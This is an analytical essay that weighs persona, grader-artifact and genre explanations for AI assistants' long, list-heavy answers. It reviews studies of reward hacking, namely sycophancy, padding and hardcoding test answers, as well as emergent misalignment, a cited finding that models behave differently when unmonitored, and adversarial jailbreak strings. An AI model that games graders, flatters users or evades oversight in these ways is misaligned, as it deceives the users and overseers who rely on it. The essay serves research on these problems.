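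If the character had spread, goblin mentions would probably have grown faster in ordinary answers than in answers with the Nerdy prompt. Suppose the model uses a nerdy voice in 1% of its ordinary answers, and goblins occur only in that voice. If training doubles the number of goblins in the voice, mentions double with and without the Nerdy prompt. If training also makes the model use that voice twice as often in ordinary answers, mentions there quadruple. Under these assumptions, nearly equal growth means that the voice did not become more common. But the example also assumes that the Nerdy prompt brought out the full voice from the start, which may be wrong, so this is only weak evidence that the tic spread without the character.

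Lists could spread the same way, since SFT on another model's answers passes on their style. Lists would be harder to remove, though. A developer can search for "goblin" and delete most of the hits, but bullets are useful in many answers, so someone would have to decide which ones to keep.

### Length and flattery

An assistant that is eager to please might flatter users and also write long answers to avoid leaving anything out. If one trait produces both habits, training that strengthens one should strengthen the other. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a grader's flaws instead of doing the task better.

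One study examined flattery, answer length and the gaming of programming tests, for example by writing the expected outputs straight into the code. It measured flattery by how often a model failed to stand by a correct answer when the user disagreed. Ordinary PPO increased all three. In Llama 3.1 8B, flattery rose from 34.1% to 67.6%, average length from 142 to 341 tokens and gaming from 3.8% to 56.9%.

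The researchers' proposed defence begins with two models that train against each other. The Hacker is a language model that learns to earn a high reward without being caught. The Auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. The researchers then train a new model with PPO and use the Auditor's estimate to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. For flattery and length, they multiply the reward by the square of the estimate. In one test, the average estimate was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits, although the reward model had scored the two groups almost equally. An answer with an estimate of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with 0.21 keeps 4%.

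An Auditor trained only on flattery could also recognise overlong answers, and the reverse. Its accuracy in these tests, measured as the chance of rating a random genuine answer above a random exploit, was 0.75 to 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Auditors tested on the exploit they had trained on reached about 0.8. Between either of these habits and gaming code, accuracy was only 0.55 to 0.62. The defence carried over in much the same pattern:

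| Auditor trained on | Habit measured | Ordinary PPO | PPO with this Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Length | 347 tokens | 178 tokens |
| Length | Flattery | 72.4% | 42.1% |
| Flattery | Gaming code tests | 61.3% | 48.2% |

Lamparth and colleagues describe flattery and length exploits as occupying nearly identical regions of the reward model's representations. They add that a model trained to exploit only one also does more of the other.

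But these representations are in the reward model, not the assistant. If a reward model treats padding and flattery alike and overrates both, a language model of any character could learn to exploit both. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains flattery this way, as a feature that correlates with high reward in the training data and that the model learns to produce. This could also explain why one habit grows during training on the other. While learning to write long answers that score well, a model may also learn to add agreeable sentences because they raise the score.

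The Auditor may simply have learned to recognise text from a heavily trained model. Its genuine examples were preferred answers from existing datasets, while the Hacker wrote the exploits, so this alone could make it fairly accurate. That ability would carry over more easily between two kinds of ordinary prose than from prose to code, which is the pattern the researchers found. They also tested whether the Auditor relied on the direction in the activations that separates preferred from rejected answers. Average accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 on test cases chosen to make that direction misleading, but the Auditor could still have been recognising the trained model's text.

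The results on code offer more support for a change in the model itself. After training on code gaming alone, the Hacker gave in to users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although it had not been rewarded for flattery. Training on flattery raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A shared weakness in the grader is a poor explanation because the grader's representations of the two exploits have little in common. Code gaming still had the strongest effect on the other habits.

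The Hacker may defend correct answers less well than the SFT model because it has become generally willing to do whatever scores well, or because its long training in cheating at programming has made it worse at answering questions. The SFT model had no reinforcement learning, so comparing the two can't separate these explanations. Ruling out the second would require a model trained just as long on code tests that it couldn't game. The Hacker was also rewarded for escaping detection, which is not part of ordinary preference training.

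### An agreeable assistant can be brief

Other evidence makes it doubtful that eagerness to please explains long answers. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, used supervised fine-tuning on conversations in a warmer style. Across five models, this alone increased the affirmation of users' false beliefs by about 40%. Training on one quality also increased a related one, as we would expect of a character trait. But the warmer models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877.

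Lamparth and colleagues found a link between flattery and shorter replies to Reddit users, but it depends on how one measures flattery. When they used a separate yes-or-no verdict from each model on whether the user was at fault, they found no reliable association with reply length. Their length penalty also shortened answers without clearly changing flattery. If a single character trait produced both padding and flattery, the penalty should have reduced both.

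These results don't contradict those of Beigi and colleagues if the link between length and flattery depends on the grader. A warm reply to someone with a personal problem can be short because it leaves out the criticism. But when a reward model overrates both padding and agreement, a model can score higher by supplying both.

Reward models also differ in what they reward. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, compared two of them. ArmoRM scored answers higher when they were formatted or sounded confident, while a Skywork model scored them lower in both cases. Both models strongly penalised flattery. If these results hold, training against ArmoRM should encourage formatting without encouraging flattery. But the test used only two or three pairs of answers for each feature, so it is uncertain even whether each feature raises or lowers a model's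 scores.

### From one exploit to another

Cheating on programming tests allows a clearer test of whether training teaches a specific trick or a wider disposition, though it is very different from writing bullet points. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained models on filtered synthetic examples, then with reinforcement learning in an environment where a model could pass by overriding the program that checked its work. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the models used a different trick. Some solutions simply contained the answers to the tests that the model could see.

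Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests showed signs of such cheating. Qwen3-8B cheated in 3% of cases after SFT and in 17% after reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit graders rather than a single technique. That is broader than the goblin case, in which the same few words, or similar ones, appeared in new contexts. But both settings involve code and automatic tests, so the models may have learned only a habit of cheating on such tests.

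Beigi and colleagues also cite evidence of much wider effects from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models that had learned to exploit a reward could go on to more strategic misbehaviour, such as appearing to comply while monitored and pursuing other aims when unobserved. Learning to game a grader can apparently change a model's behaviour in ways that resemble a change in character more than an isolated habit.

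Learning what a grader accepts doesn't always lead a model to exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how well models could predict an evaluator's decisions and how often they gamed it. In one coding environment, models visibly gamed the tests only after they had become measurably able to predict what the evaluator would accept. By the end of training, base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.60 to 0.65 on prediction and gamed the tests 45% to 50% of the time. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant, scored 0.82 but gamed the tests about as often, at 48%. The paper suggests that tuning improves a model's ability to predict the evaluator, while safety training partly holds back the gaming.

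An assistant might write long answers because it has learned that graders like thorough, well-organised replies. It would then be disposed to satisfy graders without having thoroughness as a character trait. But an assistant could also learn to pad its answers without learning anything about graders, since adding a closing summary only takes a higher probability of writing one. Hardcoding a test's answers, by contrast, requires noticing the test and departing from the task. Evidence that cheating on code generalises is therefore only indirect evidence about length.

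### Wordiness when a model is unsure

Some wordiness may depend more on the question than on the assistant's character or its grader. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) tested 14 models on questions with correct answers of at most three words. They told the models to be as concise as possible, using a single phrase if they could, and counted any response longer than three tokens as verbose.

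Every model gave verbose answers on every dataset. The abstract's figure of about half for GPT-4 matches GPT-4o's result on only one of the five datasets, which covers books and film scripts. GPT-4o averaged 29.4% across all five, with a low of 15% on general knowledge questions.

The researchers compared accuracy using recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the response. This measure should favour longer responses, but concise answers had higher recall in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. The average gap was 12 percentage points, and for GPT-4o it was 15.5. Verbose answers sometimes did better, as with Claude 3 Haiku on one set of questions, where they led by nine points.

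Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in the open models from the probabilities that a model gave to its own words. For a closed model, they sampled several answers and measured how much the answers differed. They suggest that uncertain answers run longer because no informative first word stands out, so the model starts with something safe, such as repeating part of the question. An answer can't grammatically stop there, so the model has to write more, even if no grader rewards length.

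The accuracy gap doesn't show that extra words make an answer worse, because the study compared answers to different questions, and hard questions probably cause both uncertainty and mistakes. The study also uses a very strict standard, counting a correct five-word sentence as verbose. The experiment does little to explain why an assistant writes three hundred words on sugar when the facts are well known.

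Research on verbose answers suggests one way a list can work as a hedge. The researchers sorted verbose answers that were not fully correct into five types, one of which was giving several answers in a row. Asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the right answer was bunny costumes. A longer answer can hedge in the same way by listing seven possible reasons, one of which is probably right. A grader that checks for the right point without penalising the others would then reward the list.

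The form of the wordiness changed with the task. Among Gemini 1.5 Flash's verbose and imperfect answers, 68% of those to general knowledge questions repeated the question, while 48% of those to questions about research papers listed several answers. This looks more like different ways of handling uncertainty than a fixed habit. Zhang and colleagues compare it to human hesitation, and a model could have learned to imitate hesitant speakers in pretraining. If so, the wordiness would be part of how a character behaves when unsure, not a sign that the character is generally thorough. The study compared models from different companies rather than the same model before and after preference training, so it can't show how much wordiness a grader adds.

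### Style in research on AI character

Developers also shape character deliberately. Lambert describes *character training*, which Anthropic introduced with its Claude 3 models, as the part of post-training that gives a model stable traits. Researchers choose a trait, such as curiosity, and have the model write user messages that would draw out that trait. The model then writes several answers to each message and ranks them by how well they show the trait.

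This is preference training in which the grader judges character, so the persona and grader-artifact readings overlap more than they first seem to. A grader's scores can produce a real trait, and a grader meant to reward a trait can also reward a tic, as OpenAI's Nerdy reward did. Lambert adds that much of the work is controlling particular language in the training data, such as removing stock phrases like "Certainly". Developers evidently don't rely on good character to produce good phrasing.

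In one of Lambert's examples, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt several personalities and asked each version where to buy steroids. All of them refused, each in its own voice. One could test layout similarly, by asking each personality questions that usually produce lists and counting the bullets. If a terse personality and an effusive one both wrote outlines, the format would be hard to attribute to either personality. Lambert says that character training was still largely unexplored in the public literature in mid-2026.

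Persona vectors would allow a more direct test. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose method Lambert explains, have a model answer questions under instructions that bring out a trait and again under instructions that suppress it. They average the model's internal activations over the tokens of each answer and take the difference between the two groups:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{no trait}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}.$$

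Adding a multiple α of the persona vector **v** to the model's activations **h** while it writes strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. Fein and colleagues used a similar difference of averages to find verbosity in a reward model, but a persona vector represents a trait of the assistant itself.

Chen and colleagues studied traits such as flattery and a tendency to invent facts. Feng and colleagues, whose work Lambert also describes, made vectors for the five main dimensions of human personality, including one that runs from careless to dependable. If long, structured answers are part of a persona, strengthening dependability should make answers to the same questions longer and more structured, and training a model to write longer answers should shift its activations towards dependability. If they are an artifact of the grader, training for length should barely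 move the activations in that direction. The dependability vector would have to be made from answers of similar length and layout, because otherwise it might simply represent long, formatted text.

Lu and colleagues compared whole characters by making vectors for more than 275 roles, from engineer to bard, and looking for the directions along which the roles differed most. In the models where this worked most clearly, the largest difference was how closely a role resembled the default Assistant. Bards, tricksters and prophets were at the far end from the Assistant, and engineers, analysts and researchers were at the near end. Engineers, analysts and researchers often write reports with headings and lists, so that style would suit the Assistant's character.

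The second-largest difference fits the persona reading less well. It ran roughly from informal roles, such as chef and bartender, to systematic ones, such as theorist and summarizer. The Assistant was close to the middle, although one might expect a character who writes outlines to be nearer the systematic end. But the distinction was fuzzy, and the researchers weren't studying layout. Layout could also have influenced the main result. If a model writes lists when it plays an analyst and verse when it plays a bard, the average activations will partly reflect the difference between lists and verse.

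In long, emotional conversations, a model's activations can drift away from the Assistant's end. Lu and colleagues limit this drift by adding just enough of the Assistant direction to bring the activations back to a set threshold. Their method could also test whether headings and bullets belong to the Assistant. If they do, a model that has drifted should use fewer of them when it answers an ordinary factual question, and the correction should bring them back. Lambert's printed example can't settle this because the user asks the model to be their only companion. Both the drifted and corrected replies are a few sentences of plain prose, as one would expect in such a conversation whether or not headings and bullets belong to the Assistant.

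## The case for a character and the case for the grader

The experiments described so far don't settle whether long, formatted answers express a trait of the Assistant persona, and most of the researchers were studying other questions. The arguments for the persona and for the grader each have several steps, some much better supported than others. The persona argument has a more developed theory behind it.

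### What the persona selection model claims

Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author. In one of their examples, the model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To write a believable next sentence, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Post-training then gives the model evidence about another character, the Assistant, so Marks and colleagues advise developers to judge a possible training answer by the sort of person who would give it.

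An invented example shows how the evidence would work. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to the hypothesis that the Assistant is a patient teacher and 70% to the hypothesis that it is a brisk expert. The teacher would answer a question about sugar with an outline 60% of the time, and the expert would do so 10% of the time. After training on one outlined answer, the probability of the teacher is

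$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 0.72.$$

Real training changes a model in much smaller steps, but the direction should be the same. The teacher's other habits, such as checking whether the reader has understood, should become more common along with the outlines.

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can change how it behaves elsewhere. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes expressed a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain both results by the fact that a person who shows the trained behaviour is more likely to show the other behaviour too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found the same broad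 misbehaviour after reinforcement learning, so the effect doesn't require training on written examples. The researchers compared models' activations before and after training and found features that represent misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona".

What a model learns also depends on what the training data imply about the speaker. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, but it doesn't when the user's message asks for insecure code, because writing such code on request isn't evidence of malice. Adding these requests to the training data is called inoculation prompting.

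Text about a character can change the Assistant even when it contains none of the Assistant's answers. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on traits of the characters who resembled it.

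The experiment closest to the question of layout tested a coding style. Researchers trained a model on documents saying that it adds type hints (notes on the kind of data a function handles) to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Documents describing a model's style can apparently teach it that style, but the experiment doesn't show that assistants learned to use bullet lists this way.

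The theory also allows for skills that no human character has, such as knowing the syntax for Anthropic's software tools. Marks and colleagues say that in post-training the model learns that the Assistant knows this syntax. Saying that the model also learns that the Assistant writes lists would restate the habit without explaining it. The persona reading explains the habit only if it connects lists to something else about the Assistant, such as conscientiousness.

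### Whether padding is a failed performance

Assistants sometimes write things no person would. Models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare such errors to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. In both cases, the author is trying to portray the character. But if the author chose the number as a coded message to readers, it has nothing to do with the character, and only this kind of error would count against the theory. Marks and colleagues think limited ability explains most of the odd mistakes.

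Lack of ability is a poor explanation for padding. Models usually write plainly or briefly when users ask them to, and the 2023 model GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least verbose in YapBench. Judging how much a particular reader wants is harder than being brief on request, and a model might lack that ability, but it takes little judgment to see that a question about the largest planet doesn't call for four bullets. Either the padding is in character, as in the persona reading, or, like the coded message, it has a cause unrelated to the character, such as a reward.

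A case of self-contradiction is a closer parallel to padding. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute the "No" to a strong bias on simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. They suggest that the model is trying to portray an Assistant who says no to such questions but is also knowledgeable, much as an actor might struggle with inconsistent stage directions. A model told to be concise but rewarded for length also has inconsistent directions. But this explanation would fit almost any reflex left by training, since one can always describe the reflex as something the model has learned about the Assistant.

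Marks and colleagues' account of adversarial strings suggests a different way for padding to arise. Researchers have used automatic search to find strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think these strings work by distorting the start of the answer, and probably not because the model predicts that the Assistant will be more obliging towards gibberish. Once the answer opens with "Sure, here's", the likeliest continuation is to comply.

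Layout could work in the same way. If preference training only made responses more likely to open with a heading, ordinary text prediction would produce much of the rest of the layout, as Lin and colleagues' token-by-token comparison suggests. A grader artifact that affects only the first line could therefore lead to a page that looks as if a methodical person wrote it.

### Behaviour from outside the persona

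Marks and colleagues discuss several ways an assistant's behaviour might come from something other than the Assistant persona. The most dramatic is that the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes, but an assistant's use of bullet points can be explained without this.

At the other extreme is the view that the model has no aims of its own and only simulates the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program. Even on this view, post-training may add simple mechanisms around the simulation, such as a filter that removes sexual content. A similar mechanism might turn whatever the Assistant would have said into an outline. The outline would then be a grader artifact in the strict sense, because it would appear regardless of the Assistant's character.

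Training might also create a *router*, a mechanism that chooses which persona answers. Marks and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to keep users engaged. It switches to another personality when it estimates that the user is getting bored, although none of the personalities aims to be engaging. A router that affects layout might send every factual question to a persona that writes reports. Each answer would be in character, but the grader's rewards would have shaped the choice of character, so neither the persona reading nor the grader-artifact reading would be quite right.

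There is no direct evidence of a layout filter or a layout router. Marks and colleagues cite work showing that post-training creates some new internal features, under 1% of the total in one study, but their examples concern refusals, false information and questions about the model's emotions, not length or formatting.

### From human templates to a thorough explainer

The persona reading begins with the premise that pretraining supplies human templates for the style. This premise is well supported, since base models have seen countless how-to pages and reports and can write them. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple classifier could read emotional content from base models' activations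 as accurately as from those of tuned models, which suggests that post-training works with existing representations. However, the premise doesn't favour the persona reading, because it is compatible with every other reading of the long answers.

The argument also assumes that preference training favours the characters who write this way. Graders tend to prefer thorough, structured answers, so if training changes the probabilities of different hypotheses about the Assistant, careful explainers should become more likely. How much more likely depends on how much a style reveals about a writer. Hardly anyone now uses archaic bird names, so they are strong evidence that a writer is from another century. Bullets are weaker evidence because teachers, consultants, advertisers and spammers all use them. If the brisk expert in the invented example wrote outlines 50% of the time instead of 10%, one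 outlined answer would raise the probability of the teacher only from 30% to 34%. Small effects like this add up over thousands of examples, but so do the effects of other differences between the characters, such as whether they ask what the reader wants to know.

Raters also judge one answer at a time, usually for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and rarely consider whether the same person could have written all the answers they prefer. Explicit principles may not ensure this consistency either. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the company's own research. Principles of this kind concern whether an answer is truthful or encourages violence, so a character can satisfy them in prose or in bullets.

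The weakest step is the conclusion that the habit is the manner of a thorough explainer. A customer-service agent fits about as well, because such an agent covers every likely follow-up so that the customer needn't write again, avoids strong opinions and closes by offering more help. The two should differ in how they begin, since a good teacher first finds out what a pupil already knows, while an agent may start at the beginning of a script. The assistants in YapBench often answered vague prompts with generic help instead of a question, which is more like the agent. But a busy agent also has good reason to be brief, which makes the agent a poorer match for long answers.

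### A character for every style

It is too easy to supply a character after the fact. If assistants answered in two lines, one could explain it by calling the Assistant a busy expert. A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post makes this complaint about their main evidence, that training on insecure code made models harmful. The commenter argues that if the models had stayed harmless, that would have seemed to confirm the theory just as well, because most people who write insecure code mean well and have never learned to write secure code. The commenter wants surprising predictions made in advance.

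One author replied that the training examples looked malicious rather than careless, and that archaic bird names surely point to the 19th century more than the 21st. The commenter still thought this reasoning relied on hindsight but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The author then estimated that about a sixth of the code examples included an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. The author also argued for comparing the trained model with the same model before training, which cancels out how common malicious programmers are.

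Bullet lists are more like careless code than archaic bird names, because so many kinds of people write them. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that layout reflects a persona than against the theory as a whole. To answer it, someone defending that claim has to predict what else will change when training makes answers longer.

Another commenter's example suggests a way to do this. Suppose a model has read invented documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach. Training the model to say it likes the beach should also make it more likely to say it likes football. Researchers could adapt this by writing documents in which John answers in outlines and prefers tea to coffee, then training the model on outlines alone. If it began to prefer tea, training on outlines would have led it to adopt John's character. The result would be hard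 to dismiss as hindsight, because nothing about outlines suggests tea. The experiment would show that layout can carry a character once documents have linked the two, but not that the layout of today's assistants does so.

### The argument for the grader

The grader-artifact reading rests on strong evidence that reward models influence the length and formatting of answers. When researchers change only which answers a reward model scores highly, length and formatting often change too. Long, bulleted answers have also persisted despite developers' instructions against them, so they are unlikely to be part of the character the developers intended.

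The remaining premise is that the habit serves no aim the Assistant could have. A helpful character wants the reader to understand, and summarizing a three-sentence answer at the end doesn't help with that. This premise is more plausible for padding than for lists. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people usually chose the version with more structure, so a character who wanted to please them would have a reason to use lists. Even some padding could serve a conscientious character who worries about leaving something out.

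*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a post by two critics of persona theories, explains why a reward might produce a habit that belongs to no character. The example is a model trained on text by Larry, who is rude; Bob, who is polite; and Alice, who is clever and honest. Training on good examples moves the model away from Larry, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, even if none of the three would do it. The post's main evidence is that under heavy reinforcement learning, the reasoning that models write before answering can become hard for people to read. That shouldn't happen if training only chose among human-like characters.

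*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true for the sake of argument but calls persona theory incomplete. It describes a simple form of reasoning in which a model drafts an answer, writes "wait", drafts a different one, repeats this a few times and picks the best. The loop needs mechanisms for avoiding repetition and comparing drafts that have nothing to do with a persona. The persona affects only which drafts the model writes and which one it picks. The post also predicts that reinforcement learning will introduce its own biases.

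Both posts are mainly about much heavier training than the kind that lengthens chat answers. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* allows that weak reinforcement learning may look like persona selection, and preference training with a KL penalty keeps a model fairly close to where it started. Padding is also readable, and many people write it. The critics make it plausible that rewards can create habits without a character, but their best evidence comes from text that no human would write.

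### Manners that people learn from rewards

A habit can be part of a character even if a grader caused it. Students who must write 1,500 words learn to restate the question and add a paragraph of background. Some of them stop as soon as nobody counts the words. Others keep padding their emails for the rest of their lives, and their colleagues reasonably call them long-winded. The word count caused the padding in both groups, but it became part of the students' character only in the second.

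The persona selection model implies that a different grader would select a different character, so the persona reading is consistent with evidence that answers change with the grader. It is also consistent with the failure of developers' instructions to curb the habit, since long-winded people also find it hard to follow advice to be brief. Distinguishing the persona reading from the grader reading would require examining how the habit relates to everything else the model does.

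*R$^2$A* (2026), which builds on the persona selection model, provides a useful way to put this. It divides a model's behaviour into persona selection, meaning which persona applies in a given situation, and persona realization, meaning how that persona then acts. In simplified form,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z q(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z),$$

where *x* is the prompt and its context, *y* the answer and *z* a persona. The first factor, *q*, is the probability of each persona, and *P* is the probability that this persona gives the answer. Training can raise the share of outlined answers through either factor, as an extension of the invented example shows.

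| | Probability of the teacher | Teacher writes an outline | Expert writes an outline | Outlines overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| Training changes the persona | 90% | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| Training changes how every persona writes | 30% | 90% | 40% | 55% |

Under both kinds of training, the model writes outlines 55% of the time overall, so counting outlines can't distinguish them. But when a user asks the model to answer as the brisk expert, it writes an outline 10% of the time after one kind of training and 40% after the other. The teacher's other habits also become three times as common when training changes the persona, but no more common when it changes only the writing.

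The division is less clear in a real model. *R$^2$A* treats selection and realization as two aspects of behaviour that need not correspond to separate parts of the model. Marks and colleagues say that post-training both selects and refines the Assistant, so a defender of the character explanation could count the last row as a refinement of character. But if every persona gains the same lists and nothing else, the word "character" adds little to the explanation.

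The habit of writing lists may also have started as a grader artifact and become part of the assistant's character over several generations of models. The web now contains many chatbot answers and many complaints about their bullet points. Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the personas of current assistants. A new base model may therefore have learned from its pretraining data that AI assistants write lists. Training it to be an AI assistant would then bring out lists even if the grader had no format bias.

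### Layout as part of the document

The persona and grader-artifact readings both treat layout as something the speaker does or fails to control. A third possibility, the *genre reading*, is that layout depends on the type of document. Cooks list the ingredients in recipes and lawyers number the clauses in contracts, whatever their temperament. If post-training taught the model that an answer to a factual question is a sort of reference page, the model would use headings because reference pages have them.

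*Fictionalism about Personas* defends the view that personas are fictional characters that a model generates. It distinguishes this view from realism, on which the model has the persona's mental states, and simulationism, on which the model simulates the persona. Readers of fiction don't credit every feature of a book to its characters; they don't think Sherlock Holmes chose the chapter titles, for example. If the Assistant is a fictional character, the bold labels in its answers might similarly belong to the text around it.

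Tuned models seem to infer what kind of document they are in. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of the metadata in a programming notebook, and wrote no poem. When a user's message to Claude Opus 4.5 contained only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, the model continued with what looked like the rest of a Python script. In both cases, the model continued the document it had inferred instead of replying as the Assistant.

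A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post defends the persona selection model but would extend it from personas to text-generating processes, because base models can also continue text that has no speaker, such as financial data. In the commenter's view, training strengthens whichever simple and common process is closest to the training examples. For an outlined answer, that could easily be the process that produces formatted web pages, rather than a persona such as a patient teacher.

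The genre reading doesn't explain why the Assistant chose the genre. A friend who answers a text message with a memo may follow every convention of memos, but those conventions don't explain why he wrote one. The Assistant might write a memo because a grader rewarded memos or because it is the sort of character who sends them. The genre reading also doesn't easily explain differences between developers. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more bold type and headers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the genre of a user's question doesn't depend on which company's model answers it.

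### The sugar answer again

Marks and colleagues reproduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about sugar because it refers to "our ancestors", "our bodies" and "our biology", as if Claude were human. They attribute this wording to the model's reliance on human personas from pretraining. They don't discuss the answer's headings and bullets, which a full account should also cover.

On the persona reading, the speaker is something like a biology teacher. "Our ancestors" is how a human teacher would talk, the headings separate the evolutionary causes from the modern problem, and the closing remark about moderation shows concern for the pupil. But a teacher answering one question in conversation would hardly speak in headings, which are better suited to a handout.

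The grader-artifact reading explains the layout more easily than it explains the pronouns. The bullets make the answer easier to rate, and the advice about moderation easily makes it seem more helpful. A grader might also like the friendly sound of "our", but the explanation doesn't depend on that, since the wording could have come from pretraining and the layout from the reward.

If the answer is written as a page from a health website, its wording and layout both come from that kind of page. Articles on diet and evolution often mention "our ancestors" and often end with a word about moderation. The answer also shifts, as such articles do, from "you eat sugar" to "our bodies" to instincts that "once kept humans alive". On this reading, "our" is a convention of popular science and needn't mean that the model is playing a human.

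Marks and colleagues give stronger examples of human self-description. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Statements like these aren't standard in any type of reference page, so a human persona is the better explanation for them. The sugar answer is weaker evidence because its human wording is standard in the kind of text it resembles.

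One could test whether the wording and layout vary independently by asking the same question many times under different instructions. If the model drops the headings when asked for a text message but still writes "our ancestors", the wording doesn't depend on the type of page that has headings. If it answers as a visitor from another planet and writes "your ancestors" but keeps the same bold labels, the layout doesn't depend on a human persona.

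### Tests that could separate the readings

Replacing the grader isn't enough to tell the three readings apart, because under all three, answers could become shorter and plainer once length and layout are no longer rewarded. Researchers would also have to measure what else changed. Even then, a new habit might appear because the new grader happens to reward it, so they would need to check the grader's preference for each habit separately.

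Changing the role is harder than it looks because a role can imply a kind of document. People expect a bartender to talk and an analyst to write reports, so every role would have to produce the same kind of text, such as a reply to a colleague's question. The Assistant's traits may also show up in other roles. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. The model had the coin land on the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. One explanation is that the Assistant's preferences affect the text it writes for other speakers. If its thoroughness does too, lists could appear in every role and still express one of the Assistant's traits.

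Researchers could also test this with inoculation prompting, by training a model on long, formatted answers with prompts that ask for that style. On the persona reading, an outline written on request is weak evidence about the speaker's character, so the habit should spread less to ordinary questions. But the request also makes outlines more likely before training, so training has less to change whichever reading is correct. A fairer test would compare two requests that make outlines equally likely, only the second of which implies something about the speaker's character. In the first, the user could say that a form accepts only headings and bullets. In the second, the user could ask for the answer of someone who can't bear to leave anything out.

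| Test | Persona reading | Grader-artifact reading | Genre reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the grader for one that rewards short prose | Answers become shorter and plainer, and related traits change too, such as warmth or caution | Answers become shorter and plainer, and other habits change only if the new grader rewards them | Answers resemble another type of document, with its usual openings, wording and endings |
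| Change the role but keep the type of text | Layout changes with the role, unless the Assistant's traits leak into it | Much the same layout appears in every role | Layout stays the same |
| Keep the role but ask for another type of text | Some of the speaker's thoroughness remains in an email or a text message | Extra length and lists tend to remain where the type of text allows them | Layout changes to suit the new type |
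| Train for longer answers and look for accompanying traits | Other habits of a thorough person become more common, including some that no grader rewards | No unrewarded trait becomes more common | Other conventions of reference pages become more common |
| Request the style during training, either for a form or as the mark of a thorough person | The habit spreads more when the request describes a thorough person | The two requests have the same effect | The habit stays mostly within forms and similar documents |
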